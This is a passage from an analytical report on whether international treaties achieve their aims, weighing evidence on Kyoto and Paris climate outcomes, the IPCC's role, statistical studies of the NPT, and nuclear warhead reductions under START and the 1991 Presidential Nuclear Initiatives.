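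Canada's departure left 36 countries with targets. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) used the final emissions data and trading records to assess these countries' performance in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period*. They found that 27 kept their own emissions within their targets. The other nine, including Japan and Spain, exceeded their targets but bought enough emissions units to cover the excess. All 36 therefore complied, matching New START's compliance record before 2023.

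The 36 countries easily met their combined target, emitting about 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than it allowed. The study attributes 2.2 billion tonnes of that margin to "hot air", the surplus allowances of Russia, Ukraine and other formerly communist states whose economies had shrunk since 1990. If the United States and Canada had taken part, the margin would have been about 1 billion tonnes a year smaller, so the group would still have met its target.

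Projects in developing countries supplied credits for about 0.3 billion tonnes a year. A credit represents a real cut only if the project would not have gone ahead without the sale of credits. Otherwise the buyer emits more without a matching cut elsewhere.

No country formally missed its Kyoto target, but Canada withdrew and others refused new targets. Canada's withdrawal took effect in December 2012, about two weeks before the first period ended, so it never had to buy credits or face the 30 percent penalty. A penalty has little force when a country can leave before incurring it. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but refused targets for the second period, 2013 to 2020. The amendment that set the second-period targets entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period. Global emissions kept climbing because most of the growth took place in countries without targets.

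### Pledges and projected warming under Paris

Most Paris pledges are for 2030 or 2035, so it is too early to count how many countries have met them. UNEP instead estimates how much the world would warm if countries carried out their pledges in full, and how much if they only continued their current policies. Its researchers add up the emissions in each case, run them through a simple climate model, and report the level that warming has a 66 percent chance of staying below this century.

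| UNEP estimate | Pledges carried out | Current policies |
|---|---|---|
| At the adoption of Paris, 2015 | 3–3.5°C | just below 4°C |
| 2024 report | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 report | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 report | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

The 2024 and 2025 rows give ranges because some pledges depend on outside help, such as climate finance from richer countries. The lower number assumes that the help arrives. Both figures for 2015 come from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*. UNEP links "just below 4°C" to the policies of the time. Its abstract does not link 3–3.5°C to a scenario, but the range matches what UNEP calculated for the pledges in 2015.

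Between the 2024 and 2025 reports, the estimates fell by 0.3°C in both columns. UNEP said the new pledges had "barely moved the needle". It attributed 0.1°C of the fall to changes in its methods and 0.2°C to new policies and pledges, and warned that the American withdrawal would cancel another 0.1°C once it became official. That would leave about 0.1°C of improvement from policies and pledges.

ABC News reports that the 2026 figure of 2.6°C is 0.1°C higher than the year before, so the comparison must be with 2.5°C, the 2025 figure for pledges that do not depend on outside help. The rise would be 0.3°C if measured against the lowest 2025 figure. UNEP attributes the rise to the American withdrawal and to revised estimates of past emissions. In 2025 it still counted the American pledge because the United States was legally a member until January 2026, although the Trump administration was already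 dismantling the policies behind the pledge. Anne Olhoff, the report's lead author, estimates that the American policy change adds about 0.1°C by 2100, which could account for the whole rise. The revised data may have added a few hundredths of a degree that do not show because UNEP rounds its figures to a tenth.

On its stricter reading, the estimate of warming under countries' pledges fell from 2.8°C in 2024 to 2.5°C, then rose to 2.6°C. Changes in method account for about half of the net fall of 0.2°C.

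*Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), by Climate Action Tracker, a group that rates governments' climate plans, finds even less progress. It projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, up from its estimate of 2.6°C for 2021 to 2024, and 2.6°C if countries meet their targets for 2030 and 2035. It describes collective climate action as essentially stalled for five years. If a country's target would allow more emissions than its existing policies would produce, the tracker bases its projection on the policies instead.

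That correction is necessary because countries on track to meet their pledges typically chose targets much weaker than their current trends, as the climate scientist Rogelj (2026) noted in a thread on the latest UNEP report. Tandon and Keating list Russia and Turkey among the countries likely to cut faster than they pledged, and Britain and Canada among those likely to fall short. A ranking by compliance would therefore put Russia above Britain.

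Political scientists define an agreement's depth as how much more it asks of states than they would have done anyway. The two columns for 2026 give a rough idea of the depth of the Paris pledges. If every government kept all its pledges, the world would end up 0.2°C cooler than under existing policies. This difference understates the depth if earlier pledges led to some of those policies, as they quite possibly did in the EU, for example.

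The pledges are also late and far from sufficient. About 95 percent of countries missed the February 2025 deadline for new ones, and by September no member of the G20 group of large economies had strengthened its 2030 target. About two-thirds of countries have now submitted new pledges.

| Change from 2025 emissions | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| New pledges, carried out in full | −5 to −8% | −11 to −15% |
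| Needed to stay below 2°C | −11% | −24% |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 | −18% | −45% |

UNEP now considers warming above 1.5°C, the more ambitious of the two goals in the Paris Agreement, unavoidable. On the path in the last row, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and then falls, with about a 50 percent chance of returning to 1.5°C by the end of the century. This path would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air, more than seven years of current emissions, and UNEP is unsure whether that is feasible.

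### The American withdrawal and the meeting in Antalya

The American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, the day Climate Resource released *One year on how the US Paris exit reshapes global climate projections* (2026). Without the American pledge, the gap between promised and necessary emissions in 2030 widens by 2 billion tonnes. The exit probably matters less for emissions than the change in domestic policy. In 2025, UNEP had already raised its projection of American emissions in 2030 by 1 billion tonnes, mainly because of policy reversals that the United States could have made as a member without penalty. Lower projections for China and several other countries outweighed the American increase, which helps explain why the estimate for current policies did not get worse.

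COP31, held in Antalya, ended two days late, on 22 November 2026, without adopting its main political text. The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) notes that no annual conference had ended without one since 2009. The members of the convention never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide by consensus, and a determined minority can block any text. Saudi Arabia led a group of oil exporters, joined by Russia, that blocked all mention of fossil fuels. More than 130 parties then refused to adopt a text that did not mention them.

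The draft agreement that failed at COP31 reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal, called for electricity to supply 35 percent of the energy people use by 2035, and proposed capturing billions of tonnes of carbon a year (Das, 2026, *COP31 ends with no major deal*). It did not repeat the call for a "transition away from fossil fuels" that governments had agreed to in 2023. Some saw the emphasis on capture as a way to keep burning coal, oil and gas.

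The failure has strengthened calls to drop the consensus rule. Majority voting would have let the 130 adopt their own text, though probably without the cooperation of oil-exporting countries. New START needed the consent of two governments, while a climate decision needs that of nearly 200, many of which earn income from the activities it would restrict. The practical damage is limited in one respect, since the pledges countries write for themselves stand whether or not the yearly conference agrees on anything. The smaller decisions from Antalya include steps toward a body to help workers and communities through the change in energy systems.

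### What the IPCC was for

The IPCC does not set targets or run climate policy, so it would be odd to judge it by emissions. Its reports are meant to be "policy relevant but not policy prescriptive", according to *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) from IISD, a research institute that covers environmental negotiations. The panel has completed six full assessments, in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023. Its last cycle also included three special reports, one on the effects of 1.5°C of warming.

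The panel's influence is easiest to trace in the texts of the climate regime. The panel gave the convention's negotiators its 1990 assessment, and it writes the guidelines that governments use to calculate and report their emissions, so the inventories behind the Kyoto results depend partly on its work. When governments reviewed their progress under the Paris Agreement in 2023, they repeated the panel's finding that holding warming to 1.5°C would require cutting greenhouse gas emissions 43 percent from 2019 levels by 2030.

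There is much less evidence that the reports change what governments do at home. Governments that pass climate laws have usually also heard from voters, industries and their own scientists, so the panel's influence is hard to isolate. Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025), in *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, draw on interviews with people involved in the panel's work and acknowledge gaps in how far countries take up its findings. Line-by-line approval makes the panel's summaries hard for governments to disown, but it also lets governments weaken them. Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell note that governments have used it to reword or remove passages.

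Emissions could keep rising because governments do not understand the danger, which would mean the panel has failed at its task, or because they understand it and still decide that deep cuts cost too much. The Antalya draft suggests the second explanation. Oil exporters objected to naming fossil fuels, but apparently not to the draft's statements that warming will pass 1.5°C and that the remaining carbon budget is shrinking fast. Falling emissions would not prove that the panel had succeeded either, since cheaper technology could bring them down without it.

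Governments on the panel have failed at six sessions in a row to agree on a timetable for its seventh assessment (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). Some want all three main reports in 2028, in time to inform the second global stocktake (Bomzan, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, 2026). Others want the reports to appear over 2028 and 2029, and argue that fitting the work to the stocktake would rush the authors and politicise the science. The panel selected the authors only in August 2025, so the faster schedule would give them about three years.

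At the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa, governments narrowed the choice to four schedules. Under all four, the first report, on the physical science, would come out by May 2028. The report on cutting emissions would come out between September 2028 and July 2029, so under the slower schedules it would miss the stocktake.

The dispute has also affected other business. In March 2026 the panel could not approve the minutes of three earlier sessions, because Germany, France and others wanted them to show which country had said what. The same month Saudi Arabia warned that postponing the timetable could delay the budget, and the October session ended without agreement on the timetable or the budget. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), a resumed session in December settled the 2027 budget, so the authors can continue their work, but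 postponed the timetable decision again.

Governments have argued for almost three years about when the panel's report should appear, which is some evidence that they think its findings affect negotiations. The dispute is also a consequence of the panel's design. The panel decides by consensus among 195 governments, so a country that does not want the findings to be available in 2028 can delay them by continuing to disagree about the date, without disputing any of the findings.

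## Statistical studies of whether the treaties made the difference

World greenhouse gas emissions grew by 0.8 percent a year after 2015, down from 1.7 percent before, and reached 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. If growth had stayed at 1.7 percent, they would have reached roughly 64 billion tonnes, about 9 percent more. A defender of the Paris Agreement could present that difference as the agreement's effect.

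But the size of the gap depends on which period stands in for a world without Paris.

| Assumed yearly growth after 2015 | Period that had this growth | Emissions in 2025 at that rate | Apparent effect of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | The 2000s | 67 billion tonnes | 9 billion tonnes lower |
| 1.7% | 1990–2015 | 64 billion tonnes | 5 billion tonnes lower |
| Just under 0.6% | The 2010s | 57 billion tonnes | 1 billion tonnes higher |

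The 2010s make a poor baseline because the Paris Agreement falls in the middle of them, and using them would imply, implausibly, that the agreement raised emissions. But growth had probably begun to slow before Paris. Extending a trend also assumes that nothing else changed afterwards, but solar panels became much cheaper and the pandemic cut energy use in 2020, so the calculation attributes the effects of both to Paris.

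Researchers prefer to compare countries inside a treaty with countries outside it. Both groups go through the same recessions and oil shocks, so the difference between them is a better guide to the treaty's effect than the change over time. The comparison works only if the countries outside resemble those inside, and with the NPT and Kyoto they mostly don't.

### A review of 224 studies

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues, is the broadest attempt to pool such comparisons. Hoffman, who directs a global policy institute at York University in Canada, says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects in numbers. Poirier explained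 in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that 82 of these reported their findings in enough detail for the team to combine the results.

To compare outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). A Z-statistic far from zero means chance is an unlikely explanation for the result. The team then averaged these scores within six fields. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, that treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their drafters intended, but those on security, the environment, human rights, maritime issues and humanitarian crises had no measurable effect.

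The team also compared four design features across the other five fields. Treaties with enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, tended to have larger effects. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. If that holds for the climate regime, pledge and review is at a disadvantage because it has no penalties. Results also seemed to get weaker as the number of negotiating countries grew, although Poirier and Hoffman call that pattern only suggestive.

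The same finding may not apply to arms inspections, although they are a form of oversight, because the team included only treaties among more than two countries. That leaves out the limits that Washington and Moscow negotiated with each other. Poirier and Hoffman do not say in their summary how many of the 224 studies concern arms control or climate change. The NPT would belong under security and Kyoto under environment, but each of those categories also covers many unrelated treaties. The pool may also lean towards social outcomes, since *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which appears to be the plan for this review, was mainly about health.

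A more basic objection is that failing to detect an effect does not show that there is none. Poirier and Hoffman partly concede this when they write that many treaties outside trade "have either not worked or have been insufficiently studied". The title of the original review is worded less carefully. Z-statistics also mix the size of an effect with the precision of its measurement. A huge study of a tiny effect can produce a higher z-statistic than a small study of a large one, so the averages are a poor measure of how much any treaty achieved. It is hard to see, though, what other scale could have covered both child labour and trade.

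The finding on enforcement has a different weakness. Governments may accept penalties mainly when they expect to comply, so treaties with penalties would look more effective even if nobody ever imposed one. The team's plan had already listed enforcement and the number of member countries among the comparisons to make, which counters the suspicion that the team tested many features and reported the one that worked.

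Selection can also make a treaty look harmful. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results in the review, including increases in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them. If so, the convention's poor results are partly due to which governments joined it.

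Estimated effects also varied with the date from which researchers started counting. Hoffman reports that studies found the largest effects around signing, much smaller ones after ratification and none after entry into force. He and Poirier think that negotiating and signing a treaty changes governments' behavior more than its later legal force does. Governments may also sign when they have already started to change course, in which case the treaty gets credit for earlier decisions. The main powers stopped nuclear testing just before the test ban opened for signature, which fits either explanation.

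### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty reduce proliferation?

The most careful statistical study of the NPT is *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, which uses data from 1970 to 2000. Bressler explains their method in *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay for the Washington think tank CSIS.

Fuhrmann and Lupu's unit of analysis is the country-year, meaning one country in one year. Egypt ratified the treaty in 1981, for instance, so Egypt in 1975 counts as a non-member and Egypt in 1985 as a member. They first estimated how likely each country was to ratify, given its characteristics. They then matched country-years inside the treaty with country-years outside it that were very similar on the variables in their model, including the estimated likelihood of ratifying. A member that had looked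 unlikely to join is compared with a non-member that looked similarly unlikely to join. They then ran a regression on the matched pairs.

One study estimated that a country outside the treaty had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 percent for a member. It also found that members were less likely to succeed in getting the bomb.

Matching can only correct for differences that researchers can measure. Suppose two governments have the same wealth and the same hostile neighbours, but one has privately decided that a bomb is not worth building. That government ratifies and the other does not. Researchers who match the two would attribute to the treaty a difference that existed beforehand. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge the problem, and they calculated that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. This is somewhat reassuring,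 but the most obvious hidden factor is how much a government wants nuclear weapons. Its effect could well be large, and governments that want the weapons have good reason to conceal it.

Bressler reproduces Fuhrmann and Lupu's table of 13 earlier quantitative studies. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. This count does not settle much. The selection effect makes the six positive results weaker than they look, and the other seven studies could easily have missed a real effect because there are so few cases. Only about ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, several of them before the treaty existed. Most weapons programmes were also secret, so researchers disagree about when they started and stopped, and recoding a few of them can change a study's conclusion.

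Bressler argues that better data would not solve the problem. Some countries joined because they had no interest in the bomb and wanted the help with civilian nuclear technology that came with membership. Others wanted a bomb but joined under pressure from allies or for fear of becoming outcasts, and then found that inspections and the threat of sanctions made it harder to build one. In a third group, a later government regretted joining but could not leave without revealing its plans. The treaty changed the behavior of only the last two groups, but all three look the same in the data because a government with nuclear ambitions will claim to have none.

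Countries chose whether to join the treaty, so members and non-members can't be compared as fairly as if a lottery had decided. Bressler therefore thinks the treaty's effect may be what the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call a "fundamentally unidentified question", one that no available data could answer. He allows that somebody may find a variable that influenced which countries joined but did not otherwise affect nuclear programmes.

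Iraq, Libya, Iran, Syria and North Korea all did secret nuclear work while they were members of the nonproliferation treaty. In CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, Bressler describes sceptics who think the treaty only screens countries, admitting those that never wanted the bomb. These five cases show that any such screening was far from perfect, and that membership did not stop governments from trying. Still, no country has built a nuclear weapon while under the treaty's inspections. North Korea withdrew three years before its first test. No one can count the governments that considered a secret programme and dropped the idea for fear of inspectors. Bressler concludes that the treaty probably restrained proliferation, but that it is hard to say by how much.

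The statistics are less helpful in showing which part of the treaty made a difference. Membership brings a promise, inspections and access to civilian technology together, so a variable that records only whether a country has joined cannot separate their effects. The IAEA tightened its inspections after 1991, when investigators discovered how far Iraq's hidden programme had got, and approved a stronger inspection agreement in 1997. Fuhrmann and Lupu's data stop in 2000, so if the treaty did reduce weapons programmes in those years, most of the reduction happened under the older, weaker inspections.

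### Kyoto: four studies and two answers

Kyoto gives researchers a clearer comparison, because some countries had binding targets and the rest did not. The earliest of the studies, *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011), covered 40 countries that together produced over 80 percent of the world's CO2. It compared average emissions in 1997–2000, before most countries ratified, with those in 2004–2007. Emissions rose by about 4 percent in the countries with targets and by 20 percent in the others, a difference of 16 percentage points. This difference-in-differences estimate removes the effects of whatever is constant about each country, such as its climate or coal deposits, and of whatever affected all of them equally.

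Countries without targets had faster-growing populations and economies, and once Aichele and Felbermayr adjusted for this, the difference shrank to just under 8 percent. Countries might also have accepted targets because they expected their emissions to fall anyway. To address this, Aichele and Felbermayr used an instrument, meaning something that affects whether a country took on a target but affects its emissions only through that target. Their main instrument was membership of the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and genocide. States that had joined the court were about 44 percentage points more likely to have a Kyoto target, presumably because both appeal to governments that like multilateral treaties, and membership has no obvious direct effect on emissions. Using this instrument along with past population growth, they estimated that Kyoto cut emissions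 by about 7 percent.

The instrument is clever, but Aichele and Felbermayr cannot fully test the assumption behind it. Countries that liked the court may also have had voters who were turning towards stricter climate policy, regardless of Kyoto. The study adjusts for membership of the EU and of other environmental treaties, which helps. Its data end in 2007, a year before the Kyoto targets began to apply, so the 7 percent could reflect only early preparations.

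They found no fall in the countries' carbon footprints, which count the emissions from making everything that people in a country buy, including imports. The ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 17 percentage points. This suggests that part of the cut came from factories producing less at home while consumers bought more from countries without targets, which economists call carbon leakage.

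Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, argue that the estimated cut is spurious. Emissions in the industrialised countries were growing more slowly than elsewhere before 1997. A difference-in-differences estimate assumes that emissions in both groups would have followed parallel trends without the treaty, so the earlier divergence shows up as an effect of Kyoto.

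They used the synthetic control method instead. For each country with a target, they built an artificial twin from a weighted mix of places without one, choosing the weights so that the twin's emissions before the treaty were as close as possible to the real country's. The estimated effect in a given year is

effect = E − (w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₙEₙ),

where E is the country's actual emissions, E₁ to Eₙ are emissions in the places without targets, and the weights w are zero or positive and add up to one. A negative result means that the country emitted less than its twin. Almer and Winkler did this for 15 large Western emitters, once with a twin made from other middle- and high-income countries and once with a twin made from American states, which had no Kyoto target.

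To judge whether a gap was more than noise, they also applied the method to 19 places that had no target. They adjusted each gap for how well the twin had fitted before the treaty, and counted a country's result as significant only if its adjusted gap was larger than all 19 others, which would happen by chance one time in twenty.

Canada's emissions, for example, were between 3 percent below and 3 percent above those of the twin made from countries, and between 5 percent below and 13 percent above those of the twin made from American states. None of these gaps was significant. Across all 15 countries, the only significant reduction was in Belgium in 2005, and only against the twin made from states. In ten countries, emissions were significantly higher than the twin's in at least one year. Almer and Winkler found much the same when they measured the treaty's effect from its adoption in 1997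 or from just before its entry into force in 2005.

Almer and Winkler's results rule out a large and lasting cut more convincingly than a small one. Portugal's emissions in 2008 were 17 percent below its twin's, and even that gap was not statistically significant. France in 2010 appeared to emit 55 percent more than its twin made from other countries, a gap that Kyoto could not plausibly explain. The twins were not very accurate. When Almer and Winkler made them from other countries, the typical error before ratification was above 7 percent for 12 of the 15 countries, so they could miss an effect as large as the one Aichele and Felbermayr found. The twins made from American states fitted better in most cases and showed no sustained reduction either. Almer and Winkler did detect the drop in Poland's emissions after the collapse of communism, but that was a much bigger shock than any climate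 policy. The final version, published in 2017 as *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, reported "very little evidence" of a reduction among the major emitters.

Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, returned to the finding that the treaty reduced emissions, using a newer version of the method called generalized synthetic control. It uses the untreated countries to estimate how common shocks affect emissions, allows for each treated country responding to those shocks differently, and projects what the treated countries would have emitted without the treaty. In an interview with Climate Foresight, *Yes, it was a success*, Maamoun says emissions in the countries that ratified were about 7 percent below this projection.

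A conference paper, *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties*, applies the generalized method to 34 countries with targets and finds that Kyoto's estimated effect depends heavily on what is adjusted for. With adjustment only for past emissions, Kyoto seems to have cut emissions by 25 percent of their 1990 level. After adjusting for income per head and democracy, which strongly predict which countries accepted a target, the estimate is an increase of 1 percent, indistinguishable from zero. How a study classifies Canada has a smaller effect. Maamoun counts Canada as a non-participant because it withdrew, while the conference paper counts it as a participant that failed to comply. Excluding Canada from the treated group makes Kyoto look better because Canada's emissions were far above its target.

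| Study | Countries with targets | Comparison | Estimated effect on their emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aichele and Felbermayr | 27 | 13 without targets, up to 2007 | About 7% lower |
| Almer and Winkler | 15 | Mixes of other countries or American states, up to 2010 | No lasting reduction |
| Maamoun | Industrialised countries that ratified | Projected "No-Kyoto" emissions | About 7% lower |
| *Collective Reciprocity* | 34 | Projected emissions, adjusted for income and democracy, 2005–2012 | About 1% higher, not significant |

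The two camps are closer than their conclusions suggest. The standard error in the conference paper's adjusted estimate implies a 95 percent range from roughly 16 percent lower emissions to 18 percent higher, and a 7 percent cut is well inside that range. The studies are compatible with a modest reduction or with none, but a cut as large as 25 percent looks implausible. Winkler, in Climate Foresight's interview *No, it wasn't successful*, thinks nobody will ever get a definitive answer but that any reductions were minimal. Even the optimistic estimate of 7 percent leaves out the leakage that Aichele and Felbermayr found.

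### Paris and national climate policies

Nearly every country has a pledge under Paris, so there is no group of countries without pledges to use for comparison. The same conference paper instead compares countries with strict pledges to countries with loose ones. A pledge counts as strict if it sets a limit on actual emissions that does not depend on foreign aid and covers at least six of the seven main greenhouse gases. China's first pledge fails this test because it covered only CO2 and set a target for emissions per unit of economic output, which lets total emissions rise as the economy grows.

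Between 2016 and 2022, the 40 countries with strict pledges emitted about 1 percent less, relative to 1990, than the model predicted. The uncertainty range is from 8 percent lower to 6 percent higher, so the result is no evidence of an effect and only weak evidence that there was none. A small gap opens in the last years of the data, but it is not statistically significant either.

This tests whether countries that promised more also did more, not whether Paris worked. If the agreement led countries with strict and loose pledges to cut emissions equally, the comparison would show no effect. The author thinks this is possible but unlikely. The sample also excludes China, India and several other large recipients of Kyoto project credits, because that money might have affected their emissions. Excluding them is reasonable for Kyoto, but it leaves China and India, the two countries that matter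 most for recent growth in emissions, out of the Paris test.

To check that the method could detect a treaty effect, the author ran it on the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a family of refrigerant gases that warm the climate. Countries with the stricter schedule emitted less than predicted, by a statistically significant 12 percent or so of their 1990 HFC emissions each year. The method can therefore detect a treaty effect, but this test does not prove that it would detect a modest effect on total emissions. HFCs are a small group of industrial gases that governments can phase out without changing how a country gets its energy, and in 1990, the baseline year, they had not yet replaced most of the older refrigerants.

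Some national and regional policies have had a clearer effect. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2*, studied the EU's carbon market, which caps emissions from power stations and heavy industry and makes companies hold a tradable permit for each tonne. They used emissions data by sector and the synthetic control method to estimate what would have happened without the market. They found that it cut CO2 emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes, or 3.8 percent, between 2008 and 2016, almost half of what EU governments had promised under Kyoto. They also point out that the years of low permit prices, which had led many economists to dismiss the market, can be a sign of success, since permits get cheaper when companies need fewer of them.

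Some of that saving of 1.2 billion tonnes is an effect of Kyoto if the EU built its carbon market to meet its target, but not if it would have built one anyway. Because a carbon market covers only some sectors, policy studies can compare them with uncovered sectors in the same country. But these studies start from the moment a government acts, so they cannot show why it acted.

### What comparisons between countries leave out

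All these designs assume that a treaty does not affect the countries outside it. When it does, the estimate is biased in a direction that depends on how those countries react. For example, if a steel plant emitting 5 million tonnes a year moves from a country with a Kyoto target to one without, emissions fall by 5 million tonnes in the first country and rise by 5 million in the second. Comparing the two countries would then suggest that the treaty cut emissions by 10 million tonnes, although world emissions have not changed. This kind of shift, called leakage, makes a treaty look more effective than it is.

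Project credits have the opposite effect. When a Japanese company paid for a cleaner factory in a developing country, any real cut in emissions counted in the comparison group and narrowed the gap between members and non-members. Cheap technology does the same on a larger scale. If climate policies in Europe helped to bring down the price of solar panels, countries with no targets benefited as well, and a comparison between members and non-members would miss that. The NPT may have had a similar effect, since a state has less reason to want a bomb if its neighbours have promised not to build one, even if it has not signed the treaty itself. Almer and Winkler acknowledge in a footnote that their method cannot measure such effects. Measuring Kyoto's total effect, they write, would take a "twin Earth" identical to ours except for the protocol.

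Comparable non-members become harder to find as a treaty attracts more states. Fuhrmann and Lupu could find non-members to match in the 1970s and 1980s, but hardly any states are outside the NPT now, and those that are include India, Pakistan and Israel, which had unusually strong reasons to stay out. The Paris Agreement had almost every state in it from the start. Researchers would face the same difficulty with a global AI agreement from the first day unless some countries joined years later than others.

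The superpower treaties have too few members, and researchers cannot construct a synthetic control for the Soviet Union from the other nuclear powers. The weights in a synthetic control add up to one, so the combined arsenal can never be larger than the largest arsenal in it. Britain, France and China each had a few hundred warheads, so no combination of them comes near the Soviet Union's 40,000. Researchers could compare percentage changes instead, but the smaller powers were reacting to the same Cold War, and France and China never had a surplus like the superpowers' to cut.

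Timing does little to isolate the treaties' effect either, because the INF Treaty, START I and the unilateral withdrawals of 1991 came within four years of one another, while the Soviet economy was failing and Gorbachev was trying to end the confrontation with the West. A regression cannot separate causes that occurred together in two countries. But officials on both sides left memoranda, budget requests and minutes of meetings, some of which record what they expected to build without a treaty.

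## Historical evidence on what drove the results

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, which Bush and Gorbachev announced in the autumn of 1991, led to deeper cuts than any treaty. On 27 September Bush promised to destroy all American ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells, and to take short-range weapons off surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev matched most of this, and Boris Yeltsin repeated the Soviet pledges for Russia in January 1992 and added a few. None of the three gave numbers for short-range weapons.

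Corin reports in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that part of the US military already wanted to get rid of these weapons. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had ordered a study that recommended scrapping nuclear artillery shells. The shells were expensive and unreliable, and accurate conventional weapons had made them largely obsolete. The Pentagon's civilian policy staff opposed the idea. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev, and during the coup American intelligence detected "anomalies" in the Soviet missile forces. Bush feared that a disintegrating Soviet Union could lose control of its weapons. He asked for new proposals in early September and announced them three weeks later.

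Soviet leaders had the same fear. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, describe how an opposition movement in Azerbaijan tried to seize nuclear weapons, after which the Soviet military began pulling them out of the outlying republics. Gorbachev also needed the savings and wanted to raise his standing with Bush. He proposed negotiating a binding, verifiable treaty on short-range weapons as well, but Washington was not ready to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union soon broke up.

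The United States had planned to complete its cuts by 1998 but took until 2003. Russia missed its 2000 deadline, declared in 2004 that the pledges did not bind it, and probably completed them two or three years later anyway. It says it cut its short-range weapons by 75 percent but has never given the starting number. The United States took "central storage" to mean sites far from the missiles and ships, while Russia meant any depot run by the defence ministry's nuclear directorate, including depots at naval bases. Corin estimates that the two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 weapons from service, while Sokov and Potter put the reduction at 25,000 or more, a difference about as large as the two countries' present stockpiles combined.

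### Warheads cut inside and outside the treaties

START I, the 2002 treaty and New START limited only long-range weapons, so range is a rough way to divide the cuts. The American totals in this table come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) and the 2026 estimates by Kristensen and colleagues. The 1990 Soviet total comes from the Carnegie Endowment (2005), a Washington think tank.

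| | United States | Soviet Union, then Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile before the 1991 announcements | 19,008 | about 33,500 |
| Stockpile in January 2026 | about 3,700 | about 4,400 |
| Total cut | about 15,300 | about 29,100 |
| Short-range weapons cut | 6,400–7,200 | about 19,900 |
| Long-range weapons cut | 8,100–8,900 | about 9,200 |

Joshua Handler of Princeton University estimated that in 1991 the United States had 7,165 short-range weapons and the Soviet Union had between 15,000 and 21,700, according to Corin. The table's short-range rows start from these estimates. The US government says it has cut its short-range weapons by more than 90 percent since then. Russia's reduction in the table is Handler's upper figure minus the 1,794 weapons Russia has today.

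On these numbers, short-range weapons made up about 60 percent of the combined cut. With Handler's lower Soviet figure, the share drops to 45 percent. The higher Soviet figure fits the other evidence better, because Handler's would leave 18,500 long-range Soviet warheads in 1990. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists only 10,271 on Soviet missiles and bombers that year, and a reserve of 8,000 more seems too large.

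These treaties could have achieved at most the remaining 40 percent, and they probably achieved a good deal less. START I was the only one with inspections that forced deep cuts in warheads. Between 1990 and 2001, American warheads on long-range launchers fell from 10,563 to 5,949 and Soviet or Russian ones from 10,271 to 5,520, according to the magazine and the State Department's *START Treaty Final Reductions* (2001). The two reductions total about 9,400 warheads, roughly a fifth of the total cut.

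Many of those warheads only went into storage. Bleek's *U.S., Russia Complete START I Reductions* cites an estimate of more than 5,000 American warheads in reserve in 2001. The yearly American figures also show this.

| Fiscal years | Warheads cut from the US stockpile | Treaties and events |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–1990 | 1,925 | INF Treaty; communist governments fall in Eastern Europe |
| 1990–1991 | 2,384 | START I signed; the year ended three days after Bush's announcement |
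| 1991–1994 | 8,029 | Bush's pledges carried out; START I not yet in force |
| 1994–2001 | 453 | START I in force |
| 2001–2010 | 5,460 | The 2002 treaty limits deployed warheads only |
| 2010–2023 | 1,318 | New START |

While START I was in force and both sides were carrying it out, the United States removed 2,875 warheads from its launchers but only 453 from its stockpile. The next large cut came under George W. Bush, who halved the whole stockpile without a treaty covering the reduction. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, quotes his defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, as telling the Senate that the United States would have made its cuts in deployed warheads "regardless of what Russia did".

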